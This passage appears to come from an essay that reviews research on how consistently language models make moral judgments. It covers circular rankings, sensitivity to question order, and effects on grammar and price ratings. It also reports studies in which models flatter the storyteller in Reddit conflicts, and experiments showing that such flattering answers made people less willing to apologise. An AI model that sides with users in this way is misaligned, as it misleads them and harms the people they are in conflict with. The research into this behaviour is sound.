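The models' rankings passed the weak test in 36 of 60 sets and contained a circle in the other 24. This is far better than chance, since tossing a coin for each pair would avoid circles only about once in 400 attempts. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the weak test in 10 of its 12 sets and producing six of the eight sets that passed the strict test. So models often avoid circular rankings of single wrongs, but not reliably. The experiment compared acts, so it doesn't show whether models rank people with mixed records in circles.

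Reversing the order of the acts within each pair changed the ranking, or the circles in it, in 26 of the 30 combinations of a model and a group of acts. Some of these changes may be trivial, because two neighbouring acts swapping places is enough to count, but others are not. In one group, xAI's Grok ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst of seven acts and eating pizza off a dead body as the second worst. With the order reversed, it ranked the squirrel sixth and the pizza seventh, as the least bad. People's moral judgments can also change with the order of the questions, but that doesn't make the order a good reason to change a verdict.

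Researchers often handle such problems by averaging a model's answers. When Wasson and colleagues averaged across all six groups and both orders, four of the five models passed the weak and the mixed tests. All four ranked physical harm as the worst kind of wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, much as people do. Yet Google's Gemini had failed the mixed test in all 12 of its sets.

Averaging a model's answers across two orders of asking can hide a circle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the first order a model gives a 90% probability that A is worse than B, 60% that B is worse than C, and 60% that C is worse than A, which forms a circle. In the second order, it gives 60% that A is worse than B, 90% that B is worse than C, and 90% that A is worse than C. The averages are 75% that A is worse than B, 75% that B is worse than C, and 65% that A is worse than C. These averages rank A as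 worst, then B, then C, but a user who asks in the first order still gets the circle.

Averages may still describe a model's general leanings. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) told seven older models to answer moral questionnaires as 200 invented people of different ages, religions and occupations. Answers about harm and fairness hardly varied, and around 90% fell on two neighbouring points of a six-point scale. But a model can consistently agree that hurting a defenceless animal is terrible and still be inconsistent when it compares two particular acts.

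Wasson and colleagues could only test models in settings where the models answer without reasoning first. Models that reason before answering might make fewer circular judgments, or might only explain them better.

### Bad grammar and expensive watches

The same record should get the same verdict however it is worded. Some irrelevant details seem to have little effect on the verdict. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about very good, very bad and ordinary acts, then made versions with more and more grammatical mistakes. They also made versions that mentioned an irrelevant object at different prices, such as a $25 to $7,500 watch worn by a nurse at a kidney donation. In the few models they examined closely, moral ratings matched people's very well and were almost unrelated to the grammar or the price.

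The morality of an act influenced the models' judgments of grammar and price. One small model from Alibaba's Qwen family gave a sentence about using retirement savings to fund clean water 9.29 out of 10 for grammar, but gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop. Its estimates of what objects were worth followed the morality of the act described much more closely than the objects' real prices. The effect on grammar appeared mostly in models released for anyone to run, while the effect on prices also appeared in some commercial models. The effect shrank when Cho and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to counteract the pattern associated with morality.

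Asking a model five separate questions about a person, instead of asking for one overall judgment, doesn't guarantee five independent answers. If a model's disapproval of an act affects how it rates grammar, its disapproval of Mara's killing might also affect its answer about whether she is brave or likely to kill again. Cho and colleagues didn't test that, and rating grammar is very different from judging courage.

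### Who tells the story

A model's verdict can change much more when someone else tells the story than when the story has bad grammar. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 conflicts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" posts, each in two versions, one from the original poster and one from the other party. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks about her much-needed night out. Klem and Peters counted how often a model told both people that they were not in the wrong.

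DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82% of conflicts when Klem and Peters used its developer interface, and in 43% when they used its chat website. ChatGPT instead cleared both sides more often on its website, by 24 percentage points. These differences aren't mainly due to chance, since the outcome was the same all three times in 91% of cases when Klem and Peters put each conflict to the chat websites three times.

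Klem and Peters slightly overstate the point when they say that siding with both people requires inconsistent moral judgments. Sometimes neither party to a quarrel has done anything wrong, and the models had to choose between two verdicts without explaining themselves. Each storyteller may also leave out facts that the other would mention. But the Reddit community had cleared the original posters, and the second versions came from the side at fault, so it is hard to believe that both sides were innocent in 82% of these conflicts.

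The difference between using a model through an API and through a chatbot also limits how far we can rely on the other experiments. Zhang and colleagues used APIs, as most researchers do, so someone who asks the same company's chatbot to compare two people may get a different answer.

Language models often side with the storyteller even when other people agree that the storyteller was wrong. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a set of tests that Klem and Peters later used, reported that models cleared the storyteller in 42% of such cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65% across models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts of this kind and found that they cleared the storyteller in 51% of cases on average.

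Cheng and colleagues also tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot didn't, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Across three experiments with 2,405 participants, people also trusted the flattering answers more. If Hiroki asks a chatbot about Gemma's broken foot and it tells him he did nothing wrong, he may never apologise or pay her bills, which would make his record worse.

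A user can reduce the problem by describing the conflict from the other person's side and asking again. If the model clears both people, the user has learned little about who was right. This check works only if the user tells the other side fairly, which is difficult during a quarrel.

### Longer records

Two of the demands on a consistent evaluation remain untested, including the demand that a further good act should never lower a person's standing. To test this, a researcher could ask a model to compare someone who rescued a stranger with someone who rescued a stranger and also returned a lost wallet. A model that averages the value of each person's acts would rate the first person higher. Zhang and colleagues' experiment doesn't include this comparison because all its profiles have two acts.

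The other untested demand is that no record should make a later grave wrong acceptable. People with an extreme wrong and a minor virtue received low ratings, but one minor virtue isn't a large good record. A test would need profiles like Mara's, with a killing and ten rescues, then eleven, then a thousand. It would also need to ask more than who is better, because a model could rate Mara above a petty thief after a thousand rescues and still hold that the killing was wrong and that she is a bad person. Zhang and colleagues asked only which of two people was morally better and didn't allow ties, so a model couldn't answer that neither was.

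They listed each person's two acts in a random order without dates, so a model couldn't distinguish a killer who later reformed from a benefactor who later killed. They also didn't test whether "ten rescues" and "ten years of rescue work" get the same verdict. They leave longer and time-ordered profiles to future research, and no one appears to have published such a test yet.

The closest recent work, *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), tests how models predict what a person with a given past would do next. It told eight small models to act as a named person, such as Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. The prompts first described something Alex had done before. A good past generally made the most honest choice more likely than a neutral past did, although in one model the effect was close to zero. The largest difference between a good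 and a bad past was 15 percentage points. In most of the models, several good acts had a stronger effect than one. The models therefore mostly portrayed people with a good past as continuing to act well, and showed little sign of self-licensing.

These results concern what the models predict Alex will do and don't show how they would judge Alex. La Cava and Tagarelli used up to three past acts at a time but never mixed good ones with bad ones. When they attributed the good or bad past to someone else, the effect weakened in four models, but in three that past still changed the predictions of what Alex would do with the money.
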